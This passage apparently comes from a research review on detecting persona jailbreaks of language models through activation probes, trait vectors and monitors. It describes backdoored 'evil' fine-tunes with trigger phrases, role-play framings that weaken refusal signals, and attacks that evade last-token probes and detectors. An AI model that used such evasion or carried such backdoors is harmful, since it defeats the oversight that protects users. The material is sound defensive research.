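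A 60% cut also leaves a lot of successful attacks. If a model starts out giving harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, it would still give them 26% to 35% of the time with its projection held at or above the assistant's typical value. Some harmful answers evidently don't need a low projection. (The same attacks might still produce a low projection in an uncapped model, so this is not a miss rate for a detector.)

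The capping result applies to English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the steering experiment on Qwen in nine languages with the "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian" template. Steering towards the assistant reduced harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. But in all 30 other languages they examined, the default assistant's projection was already below the minimum calibrated on English.

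### Why a causal effect is not a detection rate

Moving the activations along the axis, by steering or capping, changes how often the model does harm, which makes it much less likely that the two-turn correlation is an accident of the role prompts. For a direction to work as a detector, its readings from attacks and from harmless conversations must also overlap so little that a threshold can separate them. A direction can affect how often the model does harm without meeting this requirement, and the reverse is also possible.

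A direction can detect harmful prompts without controlling refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but amplifying the probe's direction did not make the model refuse. The direction that did control refusal was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

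In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) reversed the average change that a fictional scenario makes to a model's activations just before it replies. This restored many refusals of harmful requests, but it also raised the refusal rate for harmless ones by 33.5 percentage points in a Llama model and 87.4 points in a Gemma model. A direction that strongly affects refusal may therefore still be a poor way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

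In the Assistant Axis experiments, the outcome is always the share of harmful answers. Lu and colleagues did not score the jailbreaks alongside harmless role-play and report a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Doing so would have taken little extra work, since they already had the projections.

### The "evil" vector in fine-tuned models

The most direct measurement of a trait vector during jailbreaks comes from models deliberately trained to be malicious. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, paired with answers that GPT-5 wrote under instructions to be evil.

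They then tried 100 malicious requests wrapped in prompts that suited the evil character, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave usable help, such as working code. The success rates were 1% for the original Llama and 0% for the original Qwen. After fine-tuning, they were 76% and 81%.

Su and colleagues also trained models with a hidden switch, using 500 evil answers to prompts that began with a trigger phrase and 500 normal answers to prompts without it. With the trigger, persona jailbreaks succeeded 89% of the time in Llama and 95% in Qwen. Without it, Llama refused 95% of malicious requests and Qwen refused 97%.

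Su and colleagues built an "evil" trait vector and projected the average activation of each response onto it, using versions of Qwen fine-tuned on the health questions. Successful persona jailbreaks projected much higher than direct malicious requests that failed, which stayed near the baseline. In the model with the hidden switch, successful requests with the trigger projected higher than failed requests without it.

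The persona reading moved when the jailbreak succeeded, but the comparison can't show why. In the successful cases the model was both in character and complying, and in the failed cases it was doing neither. The text also differed, because a failed request produces a refusal and a successful one produces harmful instructions, and activations averaged over a response depend heavily on its words. A text classifier given the same responses might well have separated them just as easily. Su and colleagues describe their evidence from trait vectors as correlational.

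Another limitation is that the models were fine-tuned on thousands of evil answers, which probably makes "evil" a more prominent feature of their activations than it would be in a normal chat model. The direction may also mean different things in different models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models with trait vectors, includes a case study of "evil". In that case study, the same behaviour can be an ordinary persona direction in one model but work more like a safety policy in another, where the usual method of contrasting prompts does not recover the direction.

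### Separating character from compliance

A fairer test would use the same harmful requests in four conditions:

| | Model refuses | Model gives harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| **Default character** | Direct request that fails | Direct request that the model answers as itself |
| **Another character** | Persona prompt that fails | Persona prompt that works |

A direction that tracks character should give high readings in both bottom-row conditions, whether or not the model helps, while one that tracks compliance should give high readings in both right-hand conditions. Su and colleagues compared the top-left condition with the bottom-right one. Both explanations predict a difference there, so that comparison can't distinguish them.

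The top-right condition is the hardest to produce, because a well-trained model rarely answers a harmful request in its default persona. Researchers could produce it with a gibberish suffix or by removing the direction that governs refusal. The test would also need harmless role-play as a fifth condition, to measure false alarms.

No published study appears to have measured a persona direction in all four conditions. Chowdhury and colleagues come closest, with three of the four, but they measured a signal related to refusal. They took requests that a model refused when asked directly and placed them in role-play framings, such as a military intelligence task or a red-team exercise (an authorised simulated attack). Some of the framed requests succeeded and others failed, which gives both conditions in the bottom row. They also paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic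 and in the same form.

For each group, they subtracted the average activation of the harmless twins from that of the harmful requests. This gives a difference *r* for the direct requests and *δ* for the same requests inside the role-play. Their score, ⟨*δ*, *r*⟩ / ‖*r*‖², is 1 if the role-play leaves the difference intact and 0 if it removes it.

In the later layers of three models, the score on the tokens of the request stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 for jailbreaks that succeeded, so the activations still marked the request as harmful. On the tokens just before the reply, the score was only 0.09 to 0.14, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 for role-play that failed.

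The signal before the reply was lower when the jailbreak worked, so it depends on compliance. It also depends on the role-play itself, because it fell by about 70% even when the model went on to refuse. A detector using this signal would have to tell 0.1 from 0.3, and these are averages over groups of requests. Nobody can compute the score for a single conversation, because it requires the harmless twins.

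Chowdhury and colleagues also split the prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and output. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. The persona had less room to raise compliance because it was added last, and the roles in these prompts, such as an analyst, are milder than those in Shah and colleagues' set. Still, the persona may contribute little to the success of some attacks that look like persona jailbreaks, and a detector that tracks only character could miss them.

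### Assigned personas and the refusal direction

Harmless personas can change how vulnerable a model is to an attack. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models against three attacks, keeping each attack fixed and changing only the system prompt. They used the default and five personas, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Without an attack, the models never complied with a harmful request under any of the personas.

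When combined with an attack, the persona sometimes changed the success rate greatly. For one attack on Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 2% with the default to 58% with the conscientious persona. For a different attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 54% to 2% with the agreeable persona. No trait consistently raised or lowered the success rate. Everyday role prompts shared by users had similar effects. Telling the model to act as a philosophy tutor raised the success rate from 14% to 64% on Llama 2 13B, but only from 2% to 24% on Llama 2 7B.

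Park and colleagues then looked for a signal of this in the activations of Llama 2 13B under a single attack. They tested 50 harmful requests under each of six system prompts, and 56 of the 300 cases were successful jailbreaks. They trained a logistic-regression probe to predict success from the activations at the last input token, before the model had written anything. Its AUROC was 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. They call the probe's direction "refusal-related", although they fitted it to the outcome of the attack and did not show that it controls refusal.

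The main result is a correlation of 0.94 between the average projection under each system prompt and the attack's success rate under that prompt. It is calculated from six points, the default and the five personas, though the p-values in the appendix match a sample of five. With six points, a standard 95% interval around 0.94 runs from about 0.54 to 0.99.

The correlation also adds little evidence beyond the AUROC. A score that ranks individual successes above individual failures almost perfectly will nearly always have a higher average wherever there are more successes. The AUROC might be inflated, because the same 50 requests appear under every persona. Unless each request stayed in a single cross-validation fold, the probe could have learned which requests tend to succeed.

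Testing the probe on personas it wasn't trained on is more informative. On 15 role prompts shared by users, its AUROC was 0.890 and its correlation with success rates was 0.61 (confidence interval roughly 0.14 to 0.86). The signal is real, but it comes from one model and one attack. The experiment also tests whether the probe predicts compliance, not whether it detects harmful personas. The personas are harmless ones that an operator might have chosen, so an alarm triggered by the persona itself would be false.

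### A cooperative persona that becomes dangerous under steering

Steering results can also be misleading about which personas are risky. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models 25 personas, either through prompts or by steering with trait vectors, and tested them on roughly 380 questions across eight areas of harm. One persona was highly conscientious and highly agreeable, traits that seem ideal for an assistant. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was among the safest personas when a system prompt described it, giving unsafe answers 3.8% of the time, and the safest of all when the prompt also included sample dialogues. Under steering, it gave unsafe answers 81.8% of the time, more than any other persona, including one that combined narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

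Li and colleagues tested whether steering differs from prompting only because it induces the same persona more strongly. They matched the two methods on how strongly the persona showed in answers to harmless questions, and the gap remained. With weaker steering, the order of the personas was still nearly the reverse of their order under prompting, although this result comes from only five personas (p = 0.037).

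The effect reappeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, where the cooperative persona gave unsafe answers 60.0% of the time under stronger steering, compared with 28.8% for a neutral persona. It did not reappear in QwQ-32B, another reasoning model. In Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 27B, the choice of persona made almost no difference under steering.

For Llama, the geometry partly explains this. Of the five trait vectors, the one for conscientiousness points most directly away from the refusal direction, so adding it pushes the model away from refusing, regardless of what the word "conscientious" means. A prompt that asks for a conscientious character works through the meaning of the words and does not have this side effect.

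At the layers that matter most for safety, activations under steering had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to 0.20 with activations under prompting, while activations under the two kinds of prompt had a similarity of 0.83 to 0.92 with each other. Steering with a trait vector can put a model in a state that a prompt would not produce. An attacker on a hosted chat service can only write prompts, so a detector for that setting needs testing on prompted personas, even if its direction steers the model well.

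The overlap with the refusal direction could also distort a detector's readings. In Llama 3.1 8B, any attack that moves activations away from refusal might raise the conscientiousness reading, so a model jailbroken into playing a villain could score as more conscientious than the default assistant. Developers can check for this problem by measuring the cosine similarity between a trait vector and the refusal direction in the same model before using the vector to detect personas.

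## Tests on unseen data: what the probes catch and miss

Attackers write their own prompts, so a persona detector will mostly face text unlike its training data. A probe can score well on familiar data by learning incidental features of the dataset, such as its punctuation, and then fail on other data. A fairer test is to train the probe on one dataset and score it on another. The closest such test of persona directions covers lying and flattery, not jailbreaks.

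### Persona coordinates on ten datasets

Mahadik and Skapars tested their persona coordinates on five datasets of deception, one of them made of role-playing scenarios, and five of sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. For each dataset, they trained one logistic-regression probe on the raw activations of Llama 3.2 3B and another on just the three persona coordinates. They scored each probe on held-out examples from its training dataset and from the others.

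Probes trained on the coordinates usually beat raw-activation probes when the training and test data came from different datasets, and the improvement was largest where the raw-activation probe had done worst. When both came from the same dataset, the coordinate probes sometimes did worse, as one would roughly expect from probes with so few weights to learn. An operator with plenty of labelled examples of a current attack might still do better with a raw-activation probe.

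The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups. Probes on raw activations worked well within a group and badly across groups, and using the coordinates narrowed that gap. Persona jailbreaks might divide similarly, for example into theatrical characters like DAN and calm, unscrupulous professionals. Mahadik and Skapars also built one set of coordinates from both the deceptive and flattering personas. On a mixture of both behaviours, these coordinates beat raw activations for many pairs of datasets, so a developer may not need to know exactly which harmful persona to expect.

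Any single comparison in this experiment is noisy. The smallest test set has 22 examples, 11 of each kind, and at that size an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.1. The pattern across many pairs is more reliable, and it also appeared in the larger Llama 3 8B.

None of the ten datasets contains jailbreaks, which is a bigger limitation than the noise. A character who gives accurate criminal advice is neither lying nor flattering, so coordinates built from spin-doctor and whistleblower personas might not change at all. The results are also AUROCs, not detection rates at a low false-positive rate.

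### Why the last prompt token can miss a wrapped request

Many probes read only the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replies. These activations mostly encode the information the model uses to choose its next word. When the prompt is a bare request for malware, that information is the request itself. But when the request sits in the middle of a long role-play prompt that ends with instructions about tone and format, the activations may encode mainly those instructions.

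Doda (2026) measured how much this hurts performance in *Before the Last Token*. He used probes from SafeSwitch, a safety system in which a classifier at the last prompt token determines whether to switch on a component that refuses. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested them on harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark, both bare and inside jailbreak templates, some of which use role-play, and on harmless prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous. He also tested a second detector, described below, that reads the user's whole message.

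| Model | Bare requests flagged (last token) | Wrapped requests flagged (last token) | XSTest flagged (last token) | Wrapped requests flagged (whole message) | XSTest flagged (whole message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The requests are the same in both conditions, so the wrapper must cause the drop. Lowering the threshold would recover some misses, but the last-token probes already flag a quarter to a third of the safe questions. Widening the probe from 64 to 1,024 internal dimensions didn't reliably help. In Doda's test, detection of wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo.

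The missed jailbreaks do differ from harmless prompts at the last token, but the probe picks up very little of that difference. Doda took the average difference between the two groups and found that 2.4% to 3.5% of its squared length lies in the 64-dimensional space that the probe reads. For a random direction in these models' 4,096-dimensional activations, the share would be about 1.6%. The jailbreaks that the probe caught were mostly those that still resembled plain harmful requests.

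In every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate the original request (87 in Llama, 65 in Mistral and 127 in OLMo), the same probe flagged the request's tokens, so the evidence of harm was still in the prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly found that the harm signal survived role-play on the request itself but mostly disappeared just before the reply.

Flagging a prompt whenever any token scores high caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every XSTest question. In Llama, the safe questions averaged 0.229 at the last token, but their highest token scores averaged 0.998.

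Doda's whole-message detector looks at how the activations change from token to token. It compresses each token's activation to 64 numbers with PCA, then fits two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of moves between a few hidden states. One learns from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. For a message with compressed activations *z*₁ to *z*_T, the score is:

score = (1/T) × [log *p*(*z*₁ … *z*_T | harmful model) − log *p*(*z*₁ … *z*_T | harmless model)]

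A positive score means that the harmful model explains the message better. Doda chose the threshold using only plain prompts, but the detector still caught 236 of the 250 wrapped requests that the last-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo, with fewer false alarms.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Every jailbreak in the test had a template around it, while the XSTest questions are short and bare, so a detector that only flagged long, oddly structured prompts would also do well. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show whether the probes detect more than the template. Those requests would also resemble the ordinary role-play that a persona detector should not flag. Doda doesn't separate role-play from the other templates, and he presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a detector ready for use.

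### Role-play among the attacks that get through

Most of the failures in another experiment were persona prompts, though that experiment tested a way of blocking attacks. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), Kadali and Papalexakis trained a classifier at each layer to tell jailbreak prompts from harmless ones. The classifiers used a short summary of the activations, obtained by tensor decomposition, which works somewhat like PCA on a three-way table of prompts, tokens and activation entries. For each new prompt, the system skips every layer whose classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7.

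The test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which others had removed the refusal behaviour, so that any safety would come from the new method. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 harmless prompts normally. When the method skipped only the attention components of the layers, it stopped 61 jailbreaks, and the model answered 92 harmless prompts normally. Garbled text in response to a jailbreak counted as a successful defence.

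Most of the 22 jailbreaks that survived were persona or role-play prompts. For example, they told the model to have "no morals" or made it label its replies with a character's name, such as "AIM:". Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that these prompts repeat their instructions so often that they keep some control over the model even when it skips the most affected layers.

This is weak evidence that persona prompts are harder to detect than others. The test set consisted mainly of persona overrides, role-play and similar instructions, so such prompts would dominate the failures even if they were no harder to detect than the rest. Some failures may also have occurred even though the classifiers flagged the right layers, because skipping those layers may not have been enough to stop the attack. Kadali and Papalexakis do attribute some failures to attacks that stayed below the threshold at each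 layer, which means the classifiers missed them.

The training jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the test prompts, so the experiment tests the method only on new prompts from a familiar source.

### Reading the response as it appears

Some jailbreaks give little away until the model begins to answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, mapped two regions of activation space, one from 8,000 harmless instructions and one from 10,000 malicious ones. For every token that the model writes, they compute:

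risk = (distance from the harmless region) − (distance from the malicious region)

The distances account for how widely each region spreads in each direction. At the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless requests. As the model answered, they moved towards the malicious region, almost immediately in Vicuna 7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

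TrajGuard uses this drift to flag possible harm as the model writes. It averages the risk over eight layers and a window of eight tokens, smooths the result over time, and pauses the answer if the risk stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. The model itself then classifies the text so far as harmful or safe. If the text is classified as safe, the risk score resets and writing continues.

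Two of the twelve attacks in the test resemble persona jailbreaks. Without a defence, "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian" succeeded 97% of the time on Mistral 7B and 98% on Vicuna. TrajGuard reduced those rates to 6% and 0%. DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fiction, succeeded 62% to 91% of the time across four models without a defence and 6% to 19% with one. It also took longest to catch, at about 86 tokens on average compared with 18 to 33 for most attacks, so an operator who shows users each word as the model writes it would already have displayed a paragraph.

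Activations may contribute less to these results than the numbers suggest. Two text classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, kept the Machiavellian persona's success rate at 2% or less on all four models. They did much worse on DeepInception, which succeeded 56% to 65% of the time against Llama Guard 3 and 31% to 35% against Qwen3Guard. But Liu and colleagues gave these classifiers only the prompt, while TrajGuard also had the response. A text classifier that read the response might have matched TrajGuard.

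The judging step is also the main reason the false-alarm rate is low. Without it, the activation monitor raised the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points on Vicuna, compared with 1.0 for the full system. On XSTest, the monitor called the judge 0.47 times per question on average. When Liu and colleagues dropped the monitor and ran the judge every 40 tokens, the false-alarm rate was the same, but the added delay rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds per answer. The monitor saves time by calling the judge only when something looks wrong, but this doesn't show that activations distinguish attacks from harmless conversations better than text does.

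### Pooling scores over tokens

A probe that reads every token of a response can raise too many false alarms, which is why Doda's any-token rule failed. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by requiring evidence of harmful intent in several passages. Its probes look for help with chemical and biological weapons, where a single technical term can trigger a false alarm.

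The method averages the probe's scores over windows of 16 tokens, then averages the eight highest windows. Suppose it used only the highest two. A harmless conversation that mentions a toxin once might have window scores of 6, 0, 0 and −1, and a harmful one 4, 4, 3 and 3. The harmless conversation has the higher single window (6 against 4), but the harmful one has the higher average over its top two (4 against 3). During training, He and colleagues also penalised uneven scores within harmless conversations. Extending the penalty to harmful ones made detection worse, perhaps because real attacks can have several separate suspicious passages.

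At a 1% false-positive rate, the new method's true-positive rate was 35.55% higher than that of other strong streaming probes. AUROC had much less room to improve because the baseline was already at 0.974. The new method removed 31.2% of the remaining error, raising AUROC to about 0.982.

The gain was smaller on more general high-stakes conversations. There the method beat its closest rival by 0.3 to 1.1 points on a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-positive rates, but trailed the best probe by up to 1.4 points. He and colleagues partly attribute the smaller gain to length, since these conversations averaged about 300 tokens and the weapons conversations about 3,000. Requiring agreement between passages should suit a persona detector, but probably only when answers are long enough to contain several passages.

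Pooling rescued the probe from He et al. but ruined Doda's. Doda's probe was trained only on last tokens, so it was never trained to score ordinary words in mid-sentence as harmless. He et al. trained their probe through the pooling step, so it had to keep its scores low across whole harmless conversations. Anyone who wants to scan a response with a persona direction should probably calibrate it on scans of harmless responses.

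He and colleagues also tested the probes on models that an attacker had fine-tuned to communicate in character-level ciphers. Probes built for the original models still reached an AUROC of about 0.99. This result is one of the better arguments for reading activations, since an outside classifier has trouble reading enciphered text, but the model has to decode it internally to answer. Probes don't have the same advantage when a persona is written in plain English.

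### FrameShield: what a prompt asks and how it asks

A persona is one way of presenting a request, and the same request can also be presented as a film script, a research exercise or advice to a friend. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to detect the presentation (the "framing") separately from the request (the "goal").

They built the training data from jailbreaks generated with the PAIR attack and harmless prompts from a standard benchmark. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite each prompt both with the same goal in new framings and with new goals in the same framing. One rewrite turns a request for a guide to cheating in online exams into a film scene in which a character describes the steps. With the bare goals added, the collection has 6,269 prompts, from which they formed 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing.

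A small network then takes the activations of an unmodified language model and produces one vector for the goal and one for the framing. Training pulls together the goal vectors of prompts that share a goal and the framing vectors of prompts that share a framing. It also discourages the two vectors from pointing the same way and requires that the original activation can be reconstructed from them.

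The detector, FrameShield, uses only the framing vector:

1. Compute the mean and spread of the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts.
2. For a new prompt, subtract that mean and rescale, so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction.
3. Drop the directions that accounted for 80% of the variation among harmless prompts.
4. Add up the squares of what remains, and flag the prompt if the total exceeds the 95th percentile expected for harmless prompts.

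If the assumptions hold, the detector should flag about 5% of harmless prompts. One version uses the last layer, and another uses the layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts on a calibration set. Farzam and colleagues compared both with JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. The table gives the accuracy on their own prompt collection for four of the eight models.

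| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, last layer | FrameShield, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 82% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 58% | 80% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60% | 67% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 79% | 76% |

The selected-layer version beats JBShield throughout, but an accuracy of around 80% is far below what a deployed system needs. Accuracy also doesn't show how many harmless prompts are flagged. Farzam and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks flagged and the share of flagged prompts that are attacks. On Llama 2, the last-layer version has an accuracy of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.70. If half the test prompts were harmful, it must have flagged nearly every attack and about 80% of the harmless prompts, instead of the intended 5%.

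FrameShield's accuracy looks more impressive in a second comparison, on the original PAIR jailbreaks, but its F1 was lower than JBShield's on three of the four models. The last-layer version of FrameShield was 84% to 97% accurate on the four models, compared with 77% to 91% for JBShield. The text classifier LlamaGuard was 60% to 75% accurate on the three models where it was tested.

Different mixes of harmful and harmless prompts seem to explain the conflict. LlamaGuard had an accuracy of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75 on Llama 3, which is exactly the F1 that results at that accuracy when every test prompt is harmful. On such a set, FrameShield's accuracy of 0.92 on Mistral would imply an F1 of 0.96. Its actual F1 was 0.64, which is possible only if at most about a sixth of the prompts were harmful. The detectors were apparently tested on different mixes, so their accuracies are not comparable and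 are poor evidence that FrameShield beats a text classifier.

The separation of goal from framing is also incomplete. In Llama 3, a prompt's framing accounts for 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and its goal accounts for 18%. Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap, because not every goal fits every framing. They intend the detector to generalise to new goals, but its framing vector depends on the goal almost as much as on the framing. To the extent that the vector isolates framing, the detector could flag a villain's harmless monologue for the same reason that it flags a jailbreak.

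### Does a probe survive a change of character?

Developers usually build probes on a model in its default character, but the probes need to work when the model is playing a different one. If the model encodes things differently in that character, a probe could fail in the very situation it is meant to detect.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* compares trait vectors built in the usual way with vectors built while a prompt kept the model in another persona. The direction for a given trait, such as assertiveness, differed materially between personas, and the differences were consistent across traits. Where the directions differed, probes also differed in how well they worked. The paper's inference that monitoring may get worse as a model leaves its assistant character is reasonable.

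Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found that probes generalized better, though for a different property. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and estimated from the choices how much each model valued each task. They trained a probe to predict these values from activations, using only data from the default assistant. On unseen tasks, its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen.

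The preferences of an "evil" persona correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.146), so a probe that had only memorised what the assistant likes should have scored about the same. Instead, the probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations correlated with that persona's own preferences at +0.243. Some of what the probe learned therefore carries over, but it explained only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences (0.243 squared is about 0.06). Probes trained on any one of seven personas also transferred to the others, with a measurable bias towards the persona they were trained on.

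Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics, and placed a prewritten answer to each in the conversation as if the model had written it. In the default character, the probe scored the harmless answers higher by an average of 4.52. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful answers higher by 1.15. The direction seems to encode something like "good, by the standards of the current character", which could be a hazard for safety monitoring. An alarm triggered by low probe scores would work on the default assistant but miss harmful answers under an evil persona.

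This flip also bears on whether activations contain information that the text doesn't. Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on a separate text-embedding model's output for the same conversations. It preferred the harmless answers by 3.23 in the default character and still by 1.01 under the evil persona. This probe could flip in other cases, such as when a prompt told the model to lie, so it wasn't simply a weak baseline. For this one persona, the model's activations tracked a change of character that the text embedding missed. The flip would be awkward to use in a detector, because measuring it requires comparing a harmful answer with its harmless counterpart, which a real conversation doesn't include.

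The two studies are compatible. A probe may carry over well if it tracks a description that both characters would agree on, such as "this request is about explosives", and badly if it tracks a judgement on which they differ. Chua and colleagues found that DAN left the harmfulness reading intact, which is consistent with this. A persona direction is slightly different because it is meant to detect the change of character, but a developer who combines it with a probe for harmful content needs the content probe to still work after the change.

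Truth is a useful test case because a character can sincerely believe something false. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gives the example of a model that says the Earth orbits the Sun and then, playing Aristotle, says the opposite. The paper uses linear truth probes to test whether role-play changes only what the model says or also what it internally represents as true.

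A forum post on the study, *When role playing do models believe what they say*, explains the main contrast, which is between two kinds of statement. Both are false today and deal with the same topic, but the character would have believed only one kind. Any difference in the probe's readings should then come from the character, because the statements are equally false. A similar design would suit persona jailbreaks, keeping the harm in a request constant and changing only the character's attitude to it.

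### One "evil" direction against seven traits

Nghiem and colleagues compared one trait vector with their seven-trait profile, although they monitored models during harmful fine-tuning, not during conversations. They examined 468 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They classed 217 of these as dangerous because more than 6% of the checkpoint's answers to a standard set of questions were misaligned.

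Each monitor predicts the rate of misaligned answers from how far the model has moved along the monitor's directions since training began. Ridge regression uses a weighted sum of these movements. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, so it can respond to combinations, such as a fall in honesty that matters only when harmlessness has also fallen.

| Input to the monitor | Prediction method | TPR | FPR | AUROC |
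|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" trait vector | Ridge regression | 96.3% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 83.4% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Seven traits | Random forest | 98.2% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis of the seven traits | Random forest | 81.1% | 4.8% | 0.939 |

The seven-trait monitor is clearly best with a random forest, but with ridge regression it ranks checkpoints no better than the single "evil" vector. Its advantage therefore comes from having several readings and combining them flexibly. Nghiem and colleagues used ridge regression for the evil vector because it had done best for that vector on the calibration data, not to handicap it.

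The choice of traits matters too. The same random forest missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints when it used seven unrelated directions, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) were enough to reproduce the decisions it made with all seven traits.

A persona detector could likewise read a few well-chosen traits together, but this study's error rates won't transfer. Each reading in the study is an average over 115 neutral prompts, which smooths out most of the effect of topic and wording. A conversation monitor has only one conversation, and its topic may move the readings as much as the persona does. The study's monitors also needed calibration for each model. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before it was recalibrated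 for that model, and 16.4% of them afterward.

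## Benchmarks against text-based classifiers

An operator who already runs a text classifier will want to know which additional attacks a persona detector would catch and how many more false alarms it would raise. A fair comparison uses the same attacks and harmless traffic for both detectors, with thresholds set so that both flag the same share of the harmless traffic. Otherwise, a detector may catch more attacks only because its threshold is looser. Both detectors should also see the same parts of the conversation. TrajGuard's and FrameShield's comparisons with text classifiers each failed to meet one of these conditions.

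A probe trained on a benchmark's own examples has an advantage over a text classifier used as released. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses two kinds of text baseline, Llama Guard 3 as released and a classifier trained on the benchmark's examples. The second is the fairer comparison for a probe.

No published study appears to have compared a persona direction with text classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate. Lu and colleagues suggest that projections onto the Assistant Axis could show in real time when a deployed model is drifting, but they leave this to future work. The closest evidence comes from methods that use a model's internals to detect attacks in general.

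### Four internal detectors at a low false-positive rate

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues tested four such detectors on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. One was their linear probe, built from 1,600 labelled prompts. The other three work differently:

- MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) uses the same 1,600 prompts as references. At each layer it sorts them by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records how far down the list the nearest harmless ones come. An anomaly detector then flags prompts whose ranks vary across the layers in an unusual way.
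- GradSafe looks at how training on a prompt would change the model's parameters, and compares this with the changes from known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations of layers 16 to 29.

A fifth detector, a perplexity filter, uses only the text. The attacks came from twelve families, including optimised suffixes, translations into Zulu, persuasive rewrites and hand-written prompts from the internet. All were already public, so nobody had adapted them to these detectors.

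Tehabsim and colleagues set the detectors' thresholds to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran the detectors on ToxicChat, a set of messages from real chatbot users. The linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8% of the harmless messages, depending on the model, and MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2%. On WildChat, a second set of real messages, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

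With only 200 prompts, chance could push the rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded even that. Small samples of ToxicChat gave better thresholds than equally small samples of Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Dolly prompts scored lower than real messages, partly because the probe and MTK had other Dolly prompts among their harmless examples. Instruction collections probably also contain less role-play than real traffic, so a persona detector calibrated on such a collection might overshoot its target rate by even more.

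Thresholds set on ToxicChat brought the false alarm rate back to about 5% but caught fewer attacks. The probe's average TPR across the twelve families fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama 2, and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna.

A 1% false positive rate is closer to what an operator could tolerate. The table gives the average TPR across the twelve families at that rate, with thresholds set on real users' messages.

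| Detector | AUROC (range over models) | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.881–0.950 | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 0.786–0.947 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| MTK | 0.912–0.962 | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591–0.930 | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.521–0.595 | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

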